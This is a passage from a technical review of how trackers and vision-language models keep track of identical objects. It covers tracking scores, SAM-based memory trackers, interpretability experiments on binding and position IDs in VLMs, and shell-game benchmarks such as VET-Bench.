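It begins by predicting where each object should be by now. Many trackers use a Kalman filter, which estimates an object's position and velocity from past measurements, along with the uncertainty of those estimates. The tracker then compares every prediction with every detection. A plain distance would be misleading here. A difference of 6 pixels is large if predictions for that object are usually within 2 pixels, and unremarkable if they are usually within 6. The tracker therefore scales the squared distance by the uncertainty:

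D² = (z − ẑ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − ẑ),

where z is the detected position, ẑ is the predicted one, and S is the covariance matrix of the difference, which records how much it normally varies in each direction. In one dimension this reduces to (z − ẑ)²/σ², where σ is the standard deviation. The 6-pixel difference gives 9 when σ is 2 and 1 when σ is 6.

The tracker next rejects any pair whose D² is above a limit. For image positions with normally distributed errors, a limit of 9.21 keeps 99% of the correct pairs. From the remaining pairs, the tracker chooses the one-to-one assignment with the lowest total mismatch. The Hungarian method, a standard algorithm, finds this assignment without trying every combination. *SAILOR* (González-Santamarta, Rodríguez-Lera and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier anchoring system that used this method to assign percepts to anchors.

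Minimising the total is better than matching the closest pair first. Suppose the predictions are at 0 and 3 on a line, the detections are at 2 and 6, and the uncertainties are equal. Matching the closest pair, prediction 3 and detection 2, leaves prediction 0 with detection 6, for a total squared distance of 1² + 6² = 37. Matching 0 with 2 and 3 with 6 gives only 2² + 3² = 13.

A tracker that matches objects between frames by minimizing the total squared distance can swap their labels even when the detector locates them perfectly. Suppose A is at 0 and B is at 10, and each moves 7 units towards the other before the next frame, so that A is now at 7 and B is at 3. The total is 7² + 7² = 98 for the correct matching and 3² + 3² = 18 for the swapped one, so the tracker swaps the labels. If each object moves only 4 units, A ends at 4 and B at 6. The total is then 4² + 4² = 32 for the correct matching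 and 6² + 6² = 72 for the swapped one, so the tracker keeps the labels on the right objects.

In general, let the objects start a distance L apart and move a and b towards each other. The detections are then at a and L − b, and the swapped matching is cheaper when

(L − b)² + (L − a)² < a² + b².

This simplifies to L < a + b, so the labels swap when the two moves add up to more than the gap. Liu and Lee's rule for shell-game videos, 2*d* < Δ, prevents this. Here *d* is the largest move and Δ is the smallest separation, so a + b is at most 2*d* and L is at least Δ. The rule also works for any number of objects moving in any direction, since every wrong pair is then further apart than every correct pair.

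A tracker that predicts motion can keep labels correct even when objects move far between frames. If it already knows that A and B are moving at 7 units per frame, it predicts positions 7 and 3 and matches both correctly. The labels stay correct as long as twice the largest prediction error is smaller than the gap between the objects in the new frame.

But prediction can also cause a swap. Suppose A has moved from 0 to 4 and B from 10 to 6, and both then return to where they started. A tracker that assumes constant velocity predicts 8 for A and 2 for B, so it gives A's label to B, which is now at 10. Matching by nearest position would have kept the labels correct. Sudden reversals in a shell game can therefore make this kind of tracker swap labels.

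The prediction becomes even less certain while an object is hidden. Suppose a tracker can predict a cup's position with a standard deviation of 2 cm, or a variance of 4 cm², and each hidden frame adds another 4 cm². After 24 frames, about a second of video, the variance is 100 cm² and the standard deviation is 10 cm. If the tracker accepts detections within three standard deviations, its limit has grown from 6 cm to 30 cm, and any cup within that distance can match. Many trackers also compare appearance, which helps distinguish people in different clothes but not identical cups.

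### Scoring identity

Researchers score trackers against a record of the true position of every object in every frame. One common score, MOTA (multiple object tracking accuracy), counts errors:

MOTA = 1 − (FN + FP + IDSW) / GT.

FN is the number of objects missed, FP the number of false detections, IDSW the number of identity switches and GT the number of true object positions, each totaled over the whole video.

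IDF1 measures how long each object keeps the same label. It first pairs each true object with at most one track for the entire video, choosing the pairing that agrees in the most frames. Then

IDF1 = 2·IDTP / (2·IDTP + IDFP + IDFN),

where IDTP counts the positions at which an object has the track paired with it, IDFP counts the track positions that do not fit the paired object, and IDFN counts the object positions that the paired track fails to cover.

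Suppose a tracker follows two objects for 100 frames and swaps their labels halfway. Over 2 × 100 = 200 true positions, it has no misses, no false detections and two switches, one for each object. MOTA is 1 − (0 + 0 + 2)/200 = 0.99. IDF1 pairs each object with one track, which follows that object in only 50 frames, so IDTP is 50 + 50 = 100, and IDFP and IDFN are also 100. IDF1 is 200/(200 + 100 + 100) = 0.50.

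Neither score shows whether the labels are right at the end, which is what decides a shell game:

| What happens to the two labels | MOTA | IDF1 | Right at the end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap after frame 50 | 0.99 | 0.50 | No |
| Swap after frame 50, swap back after frame 60 | 0.98 | 0.90 | Yes |
| Swap after frame 99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | No |

The only tracker that would find the ball gets the lowest MOTA score, because its correction counts as two more switches. The highest IDF1 score goes to a tracker that fails in the last frame. A tester who cares about the final answer has to check it separately.

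### Trackers with a learned memory

Many recent trackers replace the explicit matching step with a neural network with a memory of earlier frames. The best known is SAM 2, which Meta released in 2024. A user clicks on an object in one frame or draws a box around it, and the network outlines that object in later frames. Like the word "this", the click picks out the object without a description or category.

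*Rethinking Memory Design in SAM-Based Visual Object Tracking* (Alansari, Naseer and colleagues, 2025) explains that one memory slot permanently holds the frame the user marked. The other slots hold recent frames, each with the outline the network drew in it, and each new frame replaces the oldest of these. The network finds the object in the next frame by using attention to compare that frame with the stored ones.

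SAM 2 uses its earlier outlines to find the object in each new frame. If it outlines the wrong cup in one frame, that frame enters the memory and makes the wrong cup more likely in later frames. The first frame stays in memory permanently and can bring SAM 2 back to the right object if the two objects look different. It can't do this in a shell game, because all three cups match the one in the first frame.

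Several later systems change only what goes into the memory or how the network chooses an outline. SAMURAI adds a Kalman filter to predict the object's position and favors outlines close to it. DAM4SAM keeps a second, longer-lasting memory of frames in which the network's alternative outlines disagreed, a sign that a look-alike was nearby. As its title indicates, *SAM3RL: Memory Control via Reinforcement Learning for Visual Object Tracking* (October 2026) uses reinforcement learning to control the memory.

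SAM 3 (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) can also start from a short phrase such as "cup". In every frame, a detector finds everything that fits the phrase, while a tracker in the style of SAM 2 carries the existing outlines forward from the previous frame. The system then matches detections to outlines by how much they overlap and starts a new track for any unmatched detection. It stores a frame in memory only when it has high confidence that the object is present.

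Carion and colleagues separated the detector from the tracker because their tasks conflict. The detector has to treat all cups alike, while the tracker has to tell them apart. From time to time, the system replaces the tracker's outline with a confident detection, which gives the memory a fresh and reliable picture. This corrects an outline that has become ragged or has spread onto the table. It probably can't correct a label that has moved completely onto another cup, because the detector would still find a cup there.

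Carion and colleagues also tested a version that replaced the learned tracker with conventional matching of detections between frames. They scored both versions on how well each found objects and kept their identities. On three sets of videos, the full system scored 58.0, 69.9 and 63.6, while conventional matching scored 55.7, 68.2 and 60.0. The learned tracker improved the scores by only 1.7 to 3.6 points.

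SAM 3 processes each tracked object separately, without using information about what it has assigned to other tracks. Meta's March 2026 update, *SAM 3.1*, processes up to 16 objects in one pass. Meta reports that this doubles the speed for videos with a medium number of objects and improves accuracy in crowded scenes. According to the model card, SAM 3.1 also did better than SAM 3 on six of seven video segmentation benchmarks.

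### Look-alikes and long occlusions

Alansari and colleagues compared these systems on DiDi, a collection of videos with many look-alike objects. On a quality score out of 100, the largest SAM 2 model reached 64.7, and DAM4SAM's extra memory raised this to 69.4. SAM 3 reached 70.9 without the extra memory and 72.1 with it. Switching from SAM 2 to SAM 3 therefore gained more than adding the memory to SAM 2 (6.2 points versus 4.7), and adding the memory to SAM 3 gained only 1.2 points.

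Trackers score lower on harder videos. On MOSEv2, a demanding benchmark for outlining objects in video, Carion and colleagues report scores of 60.3 for SAM 3 and 47.9 for SAM 2.1, an updated SAM 2. On the older DAVIS benchmark, the two are close, at 92.2 and 90.7. *SAM3Dual* (2026), which took third place in a MOSEv2 competition, still lost objects in two typical situations, when a look-alike was close to the target and when the target reappeared after moving a long way and a look-alike was in view. The competition report concludes that storing an object's appearance is not the same as preserving its identity.

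Errors are easier to see when a tracker follows many objects at once. In examples from *LiAM-SAM* (2026), a tracker that combined SAM 2 with a separate detector swapped the labels of similar-looking dancers. It also gave a car a new number after other cars had hidden it, and later confused it with yet another car. LiAM-SAM's own method kept the labels correct in these examples. *SAMOFT* (2026) also reduces identity switches among dancers, by using the motion of individual pixels, but describes long-term tracking under complete occlusion as an open problem. A completely hidden object has no visible pixels to follow, so the tracker must rely on prediction alone until the object reappears.

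### Object maps in robots

A robot that works in several rooms needs labels that last longer than a video clip. Many robots therefore keep an object map, a list of objects with their positions in the building and some record of what each looks like.

Older maps covered a fixed list of categories. ConceptGraphs, a system from 2023, instead outlines everything in each image and computes features for each region with a network trained on pictures and captions. It uses a depth camera to place the region in three dimensions, then merges it with an object already on the map if the two overlap in space and have similar features. Otherwise it adds a new object. A user can later search the map with a phrase that no one anticipated when the robot built it. In anchoring terms, the robot acquires the objects first and finds them by description afterwards.

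SAILOR makes a similar decision with a learned matching function that takes a percept and an anchor and returns a degree of match between 0 and 1. Each percept includes the object's category, a cropped picture, its position and size, the time, and the number a video tracker gave it. If the tracker switches two objects' numbers, the matching function uses the wrong number as evidence, though position or appearance may outweigh it.

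*REMIND* (2026), a study of re-identifying objects during indoor navigation, gives two reasons against using SAM 2 to track objects on a robot. Someone has to mark each target in the first frame, and a robot working alone has no one to do this. Trackers in the SAM 2 family also keep a separate memory for each object and have no joint assignment step, such as the Hungarian method, so *REMIND* treats swaps between look-alikes as inherent to these trackers.

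While a robot is away from a room, objects can change places in ways that better matching can't detect. Mininger and Laird's robot saved the positions of objects when it left a room and restored them when it came back. If someone swapped two identical cups on a table while the robot was away, each cup would match the other's record perfectly, both labels would be wrong, and no image could reveal the error. The robot would need another source of information, such as a person who saw the swap or a tag on each cup. Persson and colleagues mention an earlier system that avoided the matching problem by putting printed tags on boxes.

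### What the tracker has no record of

Suppose SAM 3 makes no mistakes. Given the prompt "cup", it outlines the three cups, numbers them and keeps each number on its cup through every swap. Its output still doesn't show where the ball is, because nothing in it links the ball to a number. Another part of the system has to record that the ball went under cup 2 while this is visible, then look up where cup 2 is at the end. In Persson and colleagues' system, the program that reasoned about hidden objects did this. A user can also do it by clicking on the right cup at the start.

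Meta says that SAM 3 does not support long phrases, such as one that identifies a book by its place on a particular shelf. In SAM 3 Agent, a VLM breaks such a request into short phrases, sends them to SAM 3, and inspects the outlines SAM 3 returns to choose the one that matches the request.

Vision-language models can follow an object without such help, but not for as long. In *VANTAGE-Bench*, Bhat, Nayyar and colleagues (2026) drew a box around one object in the first frame of a simulated warehouse video and asked models for the object's position in every later frame. The models had to produce the whole path in a single pass, without updating a memory as they went. SAM 3 and three other specialist trackers scored about 80 out of 100. The best vision-language models came within roughly 5 points of them over short stretches but fell further behind over longer ones.

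## How do vision-language models mark which object they mean?

A tracking program keeps a separate record for each object, so anyone can look up which cup it calls "cup 2", but a vision-language model has no such records. It represents each word of the question as a list of numbers, and each small square, or patch, of the image as another list, called an image token. Researchers have found some of the ways these numbers distinguish objects. They change the numbers and check whether the model then describes a different object.

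### The feature binding problem

A picture of a red square and a blue circle has the same features as a picture of a blue square and a red circle, so the list "red, blue, square, circle" is correct for both. To tell the pictures apart, a system also has to record which colour goes with which shape. This is called the feature binding problem. Symbols like Pylyshyn's *a* would solve it. The first picture would become Red(a), Square(a), Blue(b), Circle(b), where features with the same letter belong to the same object.

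A network could avoid the problem by using a separate code for every combination, so that the codes for "red square" and "blue square" had nothing in common. But six colours and six shapes would then need 36 codes instead of 12, and the network would have to learn each combination from examples. In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) tested which kind of code a VLM uses. They showed letters in various colours, one at a time, to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model with public weights, and compared its internal representations of them. Letters that shared a colour or a shape had more similar representations than letters that shared neither. The overall pattern correlated at 0.93 with the pattern expected from reusable features and at 0.63 with the one expected from separate codes. The model therefore seems to need a way to bind features together.

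### Binding IDs in text

Researchers first found such a mechanism in models that process only text. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, used short passages in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. To answer a question about Bob's city, the model has to link Bob with Thailand and not with France. Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the network adds a marker, which they called a binding ID, to each name and a matching one to the country that goes with it. For the name *e* and the country *a* in pair number *k*, the internal values, or activations, would be

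f_E(e) + b_E(k) and f_A(a) + b_A(k).

The *f* terms encode the name and the country, and the *b* terms encode only which pair each belongs to. To answer the question, the network retrieves the country whose *b* term matches Bob's.

Feng and Steinhardt used a causal intervention to test whether the model uses the marker, since finding it in the activations would not show this. They changed the marker, left everything else alone and let the model finish its computation. To find the difference between the two markers, they subtracted the first country's activations in some passages from the second country's activations in others, and averaged the results over many passages. Because the countries varied, their own contributions cancelled out, leaving b_A(1) − b_A(0), where the pairs are numbered from zero. Adding this difference to the first country's activations and subtracting it from the second's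 should switch their markers, so that the model puts Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris.

The results fit this prediction closely. Meta's 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model normally answered 99% of the questions about the first person correctly and 100% of those about the second. Switching the countries' markers lowered these figures to 0% and 3%, and switching the names' markers instead lowered them to 0% and 1%. When Feng and Steinhardt switched both, accuracy returned to 97% and 99%, because each name's marker again matched its own country's. Random changes of the same kind made almost no difference.

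They also altered the positions the model registers for the two names, and it still linked each person to the right country. The lookup therefore relies on the markers, not on the words' positions. A follow-up study, *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024), found that part of the activations encodes the order in which things were mentioned, and that changing this part changes which items the model links together.

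### From position to features

Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, looked for something similar in Qwen2-VL-7B, a VLM with 28 layers. They gave it images of coloured shapes, each with an unfinished caption that listed all the objects but one, such as "This is an image with a red square and a". To finish the caption, the model has to work out which object is not yet listed, then name its colour and shape.

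Assouel and colleagues examined the activations at the last word of the caption. In layers 19 and 20, the activations clustered by the missing object's location, regardless of its appearance. By layers 23 to 27, they clustered according to its colour and shape. The model apparently determines where the object is before it retrieves what it looks like. The researchers call the location code a position ID.

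To find out which parts of the network do this, they examined its attention heads. Each layer has a number of heads, and each head copies information between tokens. It computes a query *q* for the token that receives the information and a key *k* for every token that could supply it. The weight of token *p* is proportional to

exp(q · k_p / √d),

where *d* is the length of the vectors, so the tokens whose keys best match the query supply most of the information.

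Suppose an image has an orange triangle on the left and a purple one on the right, and the caption mentions only the orange one. The correct next word is "purple". The researchers also ran the model on an image with the triangles swapped, so the correct word was still "purple" but the purple triangle was on the left. They then copied the output of a single head from this run into the original run. If the head passes on the missing object's colour, the copy should have no effect, because the colour is the same in both runs. If it passes on the object's position, the original run receives the code for "left", where the orange triangle is in its image, and the model should become more likely to predict "orange".

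The causal mediation score measures how far it leans:

s = (M(c\*)[a\*] − M(c\*)[a]) − (M(c)[a\*] − M(c)[a]).

M(c)[a] is the model's score for the word *a* as the next word, where *c* is the normal run, *c\** is the run with the copied output, *a* is "purple" and *a\** is "orange". If "orange" normally scores 2 and "purple" 8, and the copied output changes these to 5 and 6, then s = (5 − 6) − (2 − 8) = 5. The model would still answer "purple", because *s* would have to exceed the original lead of 6 to change the answer. A head with a high *s* is therefore worth testing further, but a high *s* doesn't show that the head decides the answer by itself.

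To find the heads that retrieve features, the researchers replaced the purple object with a different one, such as a pink triangle, and kept the positions the same. Copying a position code should then change nothing, while copying a colour should produce "pink". The heads that computed the position were mainly in layers 18 to 21, and those that retrieved the features were mainly in layers 21 to 27. The feature retrieval heads attended mostly to the patches showing the missing object.

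If these heads find the object by matching position IDs, then exchanging the IDs of two objects should make the model retrieve the wrong object's features. Assouel and colleagues tested this with four objects in a square and a question about the colour of one of them. They first measured how the keys at place B differ on average from the keys at place A:

D = E[x_B − x_A],

where x_A and x_B are the average keys of the patches that cover the objects in those places, and E is an average over many images. They then changed the keys of both objects:

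K′_A = K_A + D and K′_B = K_B − D.

The image stayed the same, but when asked about the object at A, the model now gave the colour of the object at B in 93 to 99% of cases, depending on the two places. This result came from changing the keys from layer 21 onwards, where the feature retrieval heads are. Changing the keys only in earlier layers, or in all layers, was far less effective.

### How general is the mechanism?

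*Visual Symbolic Mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the study, covers seven models with up to 32 billion parameters and describes an earlier step in more detail. When the caption mentions a red square, heads in layers 12 to 16 of Qwen2-VL find the matching patches and attach the square's position ID to the words. Heads in layers 18 and 19 then select the position ID of an object the caption has not mentioned, and heads in layers 20 to 27 retrieve that object's features.

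The researchers also used realistic computer-generated scenes with two coloured animals. Exchanging the IDs for "left" and "right" changed the answer as predicted in more than 79% of cases, in every model and at each of the three steps. These results are for the most effective settings found in a search over the strength of the change and the number of heads.

The same heads matter for counting. The largest model has 2,560 heads. When the researchers switched off the 250 with the highest mediation scores, the model's accuracy at counting shapes fell to zero. When they switched off the 500 with the lowest scores, its accuracy was still close to 70%.

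A position ID can stand for an object's place relative to other objects rather than a fixed place in the image. Assouel and colleagues put a square of four objects in different corners of a three-by-three grid, so the object in the centre of the grid was sometimes the top left of the four and sometimes the bottom right. In the Qwen models, the ID mostly followed the object's place among the four rather than its place in the grid. The difference was less clear in LLaVA, another family of models.

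### When binding fails

VLMs make more mistakes when objects share features. In a picture of a red square, a red circle, a blue square and a blue circle, for example, a search for "red square" also partly matches the red circle and the blue square. Assouel and colleagues found that the models' position IDs were less distinct in such images than in images where every object had its own colour and shape.

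To test whether this caused the mistakes, they averaged the output of the heads that select the ID over correct answers on the easier images, separately for each place in the grid. They then inserted these clearer IDs while the models worked on the harder images:

| Model | Objects with distinct features | Objects with shared features | Shared features, clearer IDs inserted | Share of the gap closed |
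|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 70.3% | 27.5% | 32.1% | 11% |
| LLaVA 1.5 13B | 75.0% | 41.2% | 51.6% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 91.2% | 69.0% | 80.1% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 89.9% | 51.2% | 62.3% | 29% |

The clearer IDs helped every model, so unclear position IDs cause some binding errors. But they closed only between a tenth and a half of the gap. Some errors may arise when the model retrieves the features, or in heads that the researchers did not change. In the 2025 experiments on Qwen2-VL-7B, replacing all the activations at the last word in one layer closed about half the gap.

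Haputhanthri and colleagues saw the interference directly in a search task with 50 letters. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B had to find a green T, for example, it gave more attention to green letters and other Ts than to letters that were neither green nor Ts.

### Where the position information comes from

In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) investigated which part of a VLM produces the position information. They studied five models with 2 to 12 billion parameters, using images of three objects in a row or column and questions about which object was beside, above or below another.

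Cui and colleagues trained a simple classifier, known as a probe, to tell from an object's image tokens whether the object came first, second or third. The tokens came straight from the vision encoder, before the language model had processed them, and the probe was almost always right. It also gave consistent answers for the background. Empty patches above and below the left-hand object had the code for "left", so the codes formed vertical strips in the image.

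The strips of background around the squares affect the models' answers. Cui and colleagues swapped the tokens of the left and right squares with tokens from another image, keeping the colours the same so that only the position information changed. This did not reliably change the answer unless they also swapped the tokens of the strips.

This seems to conflict with the key-swapping experiment, which changed only the patches that showed the objects. The two experiments probably affect different steps. Cui and colleagues changed the information a model uses to determine which object is to the left of another, and some of that information comes from the background. The key swap changed where the model attends after it has determined a position.

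The language model can also produce its own position information. When Cui and colleagues removed the vision encoder's position information from the image tokens, accuracy fell but stayed above chance. After this removal, swapping only the squares' tokens in the middle layers did change the answer, which suggests that the language model had added its own position information to those tokens. When the encoder's information is intact, the language model's own version plays only a minor role.

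Strengthening the encoder's signal can correct mistakes on ordinary photographs. Cui and colleagues added their probes' learned directions to every image token, without giving the model the objects' locations. This corrected 54.5% of Qwen2-VL-2B's errors on questions about spatial relations and 40.2% of Gemma-3-4B's. Adding random directions corrected 13.1% and 9.6%, respectively.

The position information also reaches the words of the question. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, placed pictures of objects in different cells of a grid and recorded the activations at the word for the object. From the activations for each cell they subtracted the average over all cells:

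Δ(i, j) = φ(i, j) − φ̄.

The remainder, averaged over many objects, encodes the location (i, j) but not the kind of object. Kang and colleagues then added these codes to words in questions about photographs, choosing the codes most likely to reverse the answer. Across 11 models, this reversed a median of almost 65% of the answers, compared with about 30% for random vectors of the same size. So when a question asks whether the dog is to the left of the cat, the model's representation of the word "dog" includes that dog's location.

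### A mark for the object in question

Position IDs distinguish the objects in an image, much as numbering them would. In *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) looked in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B for a different kind of marker, one that shows which object the question is about.

The question had to come before the image because each token in these models can draw only on earlier ones, so a question placed after the image can't affect the image tokens. Song and colleagues asked three kinds of question about images of three shapes with different colours: counting questions (such as how many shapes were red), yes/no questions (whether the image had a circle), and spatial questions (which shape was above, below or to one side of another).

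For each kind of question, Song and colleagues trained a probe on 1,000 images to tell from an object's image tokens whether the question was about that object. The probe did little better than guessing in the early layers but was much more accurate in the middle and later layers. When they repeated the procedure with no text, with a caption listing every object, or with a caption describing objects not in the image, the probe stayed at chance.

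These controls don't test what happens when the text mentions one object without asking about it, because a caption that lists every object mentions them all equally. The spatial questions help fill this gap. A question about the shape above the green square mentions only the green square, and the probe had to distinguish the other two shapes. Since the question mentions neither of them, the difference must come from the model working out which one the question is about.

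To see whether the models use this marker, Song and colleagues ran each image with two questions about different objects. They took an object's activations when the question was about that object and subtracted its activations when the question was about something else. Averaging these differences over many images gave a single direction, which they call a reference representation. They could then add this direction to any object's tokens or subtract it from them.

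When the model was asked how many green shapes were in an image that had one, adding the direction to a blue cross could make it answer "2", and subtracting the direction from the green shape could make it answer "0". For yes/no questions, the researchers tried to reverse the answer. For spatial questions, they subtracted the direction from the correct shape and added it to another, expecting the model to name that other shape instead.

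They ran these tests on 1,000 questions of each kind that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had answered correctly without intervention. The intervention changed the answer as intended in about 60% of counting questions and nearly all of the others. Random vectors of the same size did worse. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the lower figure for counting suggests the model also relies on other information.

Directions from one kind of question usually worked for the others, except that the direction from the spatial questions did not transfer well to counting. This may be because each spatial question was about exactly one object, while a counting question can be about several or none. Directions computed from the simple shapes also worked on 100 photographs of everyday objects.

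The reference representation is rather like the word "this". It is roughly the same whichever object it marks, and it doesn't describe the object, since the blue cross in the counting example was still blue. But the model used a description in the question, such as "above the green square", to place the mark. The experiments therefore show that the mark doesn't depend on the object's own features, but they don't show the model referring to an object without starting from a description.

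They also don't show what happens when two objects look the same. Song and colleagues never used two objects with the same colour or shape in one image, and their photographs never showed two objects of the same kind. If an image showed three identical cups, a question would have to single out one by its position.

Once the model has marked an object, later layers strengthen the representation of its colour and shape. When Song and colleagues froze the marked object's tokens to prevent this, the model became less confident in the right answer. *Language Elicits Emergent Symbol Processing in Vision Foundation Models* reports a related effect in a vision network that receives the question directly. The network's middle layers separate scenes that contain the object in question from scenes that don't.

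### Pointing with coordinates

The markers described so far are hidden inside the network. Users and robots need markers they can read, such as coordinates written out by the model. The Molmo family of open models learned to write these from training examples. When asked to count the people in a photograph, Molmo writes a horizontal and a vertical position for each person and then gives the total, so anyone can check where each point falls.

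Molmo's training rewards the right coordinates in the text but not any particular pattern of attention inside the network. Haputhanthri and colleagues therefore checked whether Molmo-7B attends to each object as it writes that object's coordinates. They computed the centre of the model's attention over the image,

x_c = Σ x·A(x, y) / Σ A(x, y),

and likewise for the vertical position. A(x, y) is the attention to each patch, and they ignored any patch with less than 90% of the maximum. The centre moved from object to object along with the coordinates, and the match was closest in layer 19.

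They then replaced the model's attention for one object with its attention for another. This swap had by far the largest effect on the coordinates the model wrote when made in layer 19, where a few heads, which Haputhanthri and colleagues call search heads, accounted for much of the effect. They found similar heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and switching off just a few of them sharply reduced the model's accuracy.

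The swaps also showed that Molmo works through a scene by continuing from the furthest object it has reached. Suppose it would normally point to eight people in order from 1 to 8. If it receives its attention for person 5 when it is due to point to person 2, it points to person 5 and then person 6, skipping persons 2 to 4. If it receives its attention for person 2 when it is due to point to person 5, it points to person 2 again and then continues with person 5, not person 3. When the researchers exchanged the two, Molmo went from person 5 to person 6, and after later returning to person 2, it resumed from the furthest person it had already reached.

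Haputhanthri and colleagues conclude that Molmo has a built-in order and keeps a record of what it has counted. The record seems limited, because Molmo didn't go back for the people it skipped, which it could have done with a full list of those it had counted. It behaved as if it stored only how far it had got. It may not need to store even that internally, because the coordinates it has already written are part of its input.

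### What training to point changes

Haputhanthri and colleagues tested whether pointing reduces binding errors by training some versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer directly and others to point to each object, describe it and then answer. One task was to find a letter of a certain colour among 50, and the training images never contained more than one such letter. Both versions were almost perfect on new images with a single target, but only the pointing version still did well when there was more than one. Extra targets should make the task easier, so the direct version had probably learned some regularity of the training images rather than how to search.

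For counting, the training images had up to 10 shapes and the test images had 11 to 15. The pointing version generalised well, but the direct version's accuracy fell to zero, perhaps because it had learned that the answer was never above 10. On real photographs, the pointing version again generalised better, but both versions had trouble even with the numbers they had trained on.

The model did best when it wrote each object's coordinates before describing it, and worse when it described the object first or wrote dots in place of the coordinates. Writing the coordinates first resembles Pylyshyn's account of human vision, in which the visual system selects an object and only then looks up its properties. After training, the model gave more attention to the target and much less to letters that shared a feature with it.

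Haputhanthri and colleagues say that pointing eliminates binding errors. Their results support this for searching and counting in simple artificial scenes, but those on photographs show that pointing doesn't solve everything. Their method also needs training examples with the right coordinates, which would be hard to supply for every kind of task.

Coordinates can distinguish objects that look the same. The search task included many identical letters, and the model could point to each one separately. But a pair of coordinates refers to a place in one image. If someone moves a cup after the model points to it, the same coordinates may pick out an empty spot on the table or another cup.

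### Numbered marks

Set-of-Mark, a method Microsoft researchers introduced in 2023, puts the markers on the image itself. A segmentation program such as SAM outlines the objects, and ordinary software then prints a number on each one. The VLM receives the numbered image and can answer "3" instead of giving a description or coordinates. The software records which outline has which number, so a robot or another program can find the exact region the model chose.

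In the three-cup example, the numbered marks remove one difficulty by making identical cups look different. Lee and colleagues' robot used a similar idea when it tinted the user's cup and called it "the red cup". Set-of-Mark still relies on software to separate the cups and track them. If the segmentation program outlines two touching cups as one object, they share a number, and the model can't use it to refer to just one of them. If the cups move, a tracker must keep each number on its cup, so an identity switch will also switch the printed numbers.

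### Objects or places?

The position ID experiments used only still images, so an index of the object and an index of its place would have produced the same results, as in Nissen's experiments on human vision. The two would give different results in a shell game. If the left cup is indexed and then swaps places with the middle cup, an index of the object moves with it to the middle, while an index of the place stays on the left and now picks out the other cup.

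Assouel and colleagues compare their position IDs with Pylyshyn's visual indexes. Both pick out an object without encoding its colour or shape. But Pylyshyn's index stays with an object as it moves, and experiments with still images can't show whether a position ID does the same. The finding that the Qwen models encode relative position doesn't show this either, because when two cups trade places, their positions relative to the other cups also change.

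The experiment in which two triangles changed places between images does not either. The position IDs stayed with the places rather than moving with the triangles, but the model processed each image in a separate run, so it had no basis for treating the purple triangle in one image as the same individual as the purple triangle in the other.

The strips that Cui and colleagues found are better evidence that models mark places than that they mark objects. An empty patch of background has much the same position code as the object below it, so the vision encoder's code seems to describe the layout of the image rather than its objects. The language model could still use that layout to build a representation that belongs to an object. Song and colleagues' reference representation is a candidate, since the model adds it to the patches of one object and not to those of others. But they too tested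 it on still images.

These experiments used open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, because researchers need access to a model's activations to change them. The mechanism was similar across several families and sizes, which gives some reason to expect it in larger models. The leading commercial models could have other mechanisms too, particularly if they make fewer binding errors.

Kang and colleagues extended their work to video. In LLaVA-Video and two other models, they found that codes at the word for an object represented when the object appeared in the video. In LLaVA-Video, adding the code for a later time made the model more likely to answer "after", and adding the code for an earlier time made it more likely to answer "before". This is evidence that a model can attach a time, as well as a place, to an object. But the questions were about the order in which things appeared, so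 the model never had to determine whether a cup in one frame was the same cup as in an earlier frame.

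## Do models keep hold of an object when it moves, is hidden or has look-alikes?

Videos of shell games can test whether a model keeps track of an object as it moves among look-alikes, which still images cannot. In March 2026, Liu and Lee released VET-Bench, a set of 100 such videos. In 50 of them, a ball lies under one of three identical cups. In the other 50, one of three cards is the queen of hearts, which is turned face down before the shuffling starts. Each video lasts about 12 seconds and contains five swaps. The model has to give the final position of the ball or queen (left, middle or right), so guessing would be correct 33% of the time.

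Every existing model tested, including Google's Gemini-3-Pro, scored close to 33%. Each swap takes two seconds, so even a model that samples one frame per second gets the two frames it needs. Some models answered without explanation. Others described the shuffling vaguely and answered as if the cups had returned to where they started. Gemini-3-Pro listed specific swaps and updated the ball's position after each one, but some of those swaps had never happened.

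With no swaps, most models were almost always right, so they could detect the ball and interpret the question. A single swap lowered their accuracy substantially, and with more swaps it soon fell to chance. Using two cups instead of three didn't help, even though a player then only needs to know whether the number of swaps is odd or even. The Gemini-3 models made mistakes even with no swaps. They often reported a long series of swaps that never took place when asked where the ball was at the end, but were nearly always right when asked where it was at the start.

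### Shortcuts in real shell games

Models had seemed much better at this. The Perception Test, a video benchmark from 2023, includes recordings of people playing shell games, and Gemini-3-Pro scored 80% on the full dataset. Liu and Lee examined the 189 shell-game clips in its test set and found that many don't require tracking. In some, the cups are transparent or look different from one another. A few continue until someone lifts the cups and reveals the answer.

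After they removed these 82 clips, 107 remained, and Gemini-3-Pro got 39 of them right (36.45%). On the 65 clips with three cups and at least one swap, it scored 30.77%, slightly below chance. Even a perfect score on the excluded clips would have given it only 64% on all 189, so the 80% probably covers other questions as well. Part of the drop from 80% may come from comparing different sets of questions, but the scores on the filtered clips agree with those on VET-Bench.

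Drawn marks can also make the task easier. In another benchmark, VideoReasonBench, arrows on the frames show which cups are changing places. Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 56% on it but was near chance on VET-Bench, where only the motion shows the swaps.

### What the complexity proof covers

Liu and Lee also asked whether a transformer that answers straight away could track identical objects even in principle. The final arrangement depends on the order of all the swaps, so counting how often each one occurred isn't enough.

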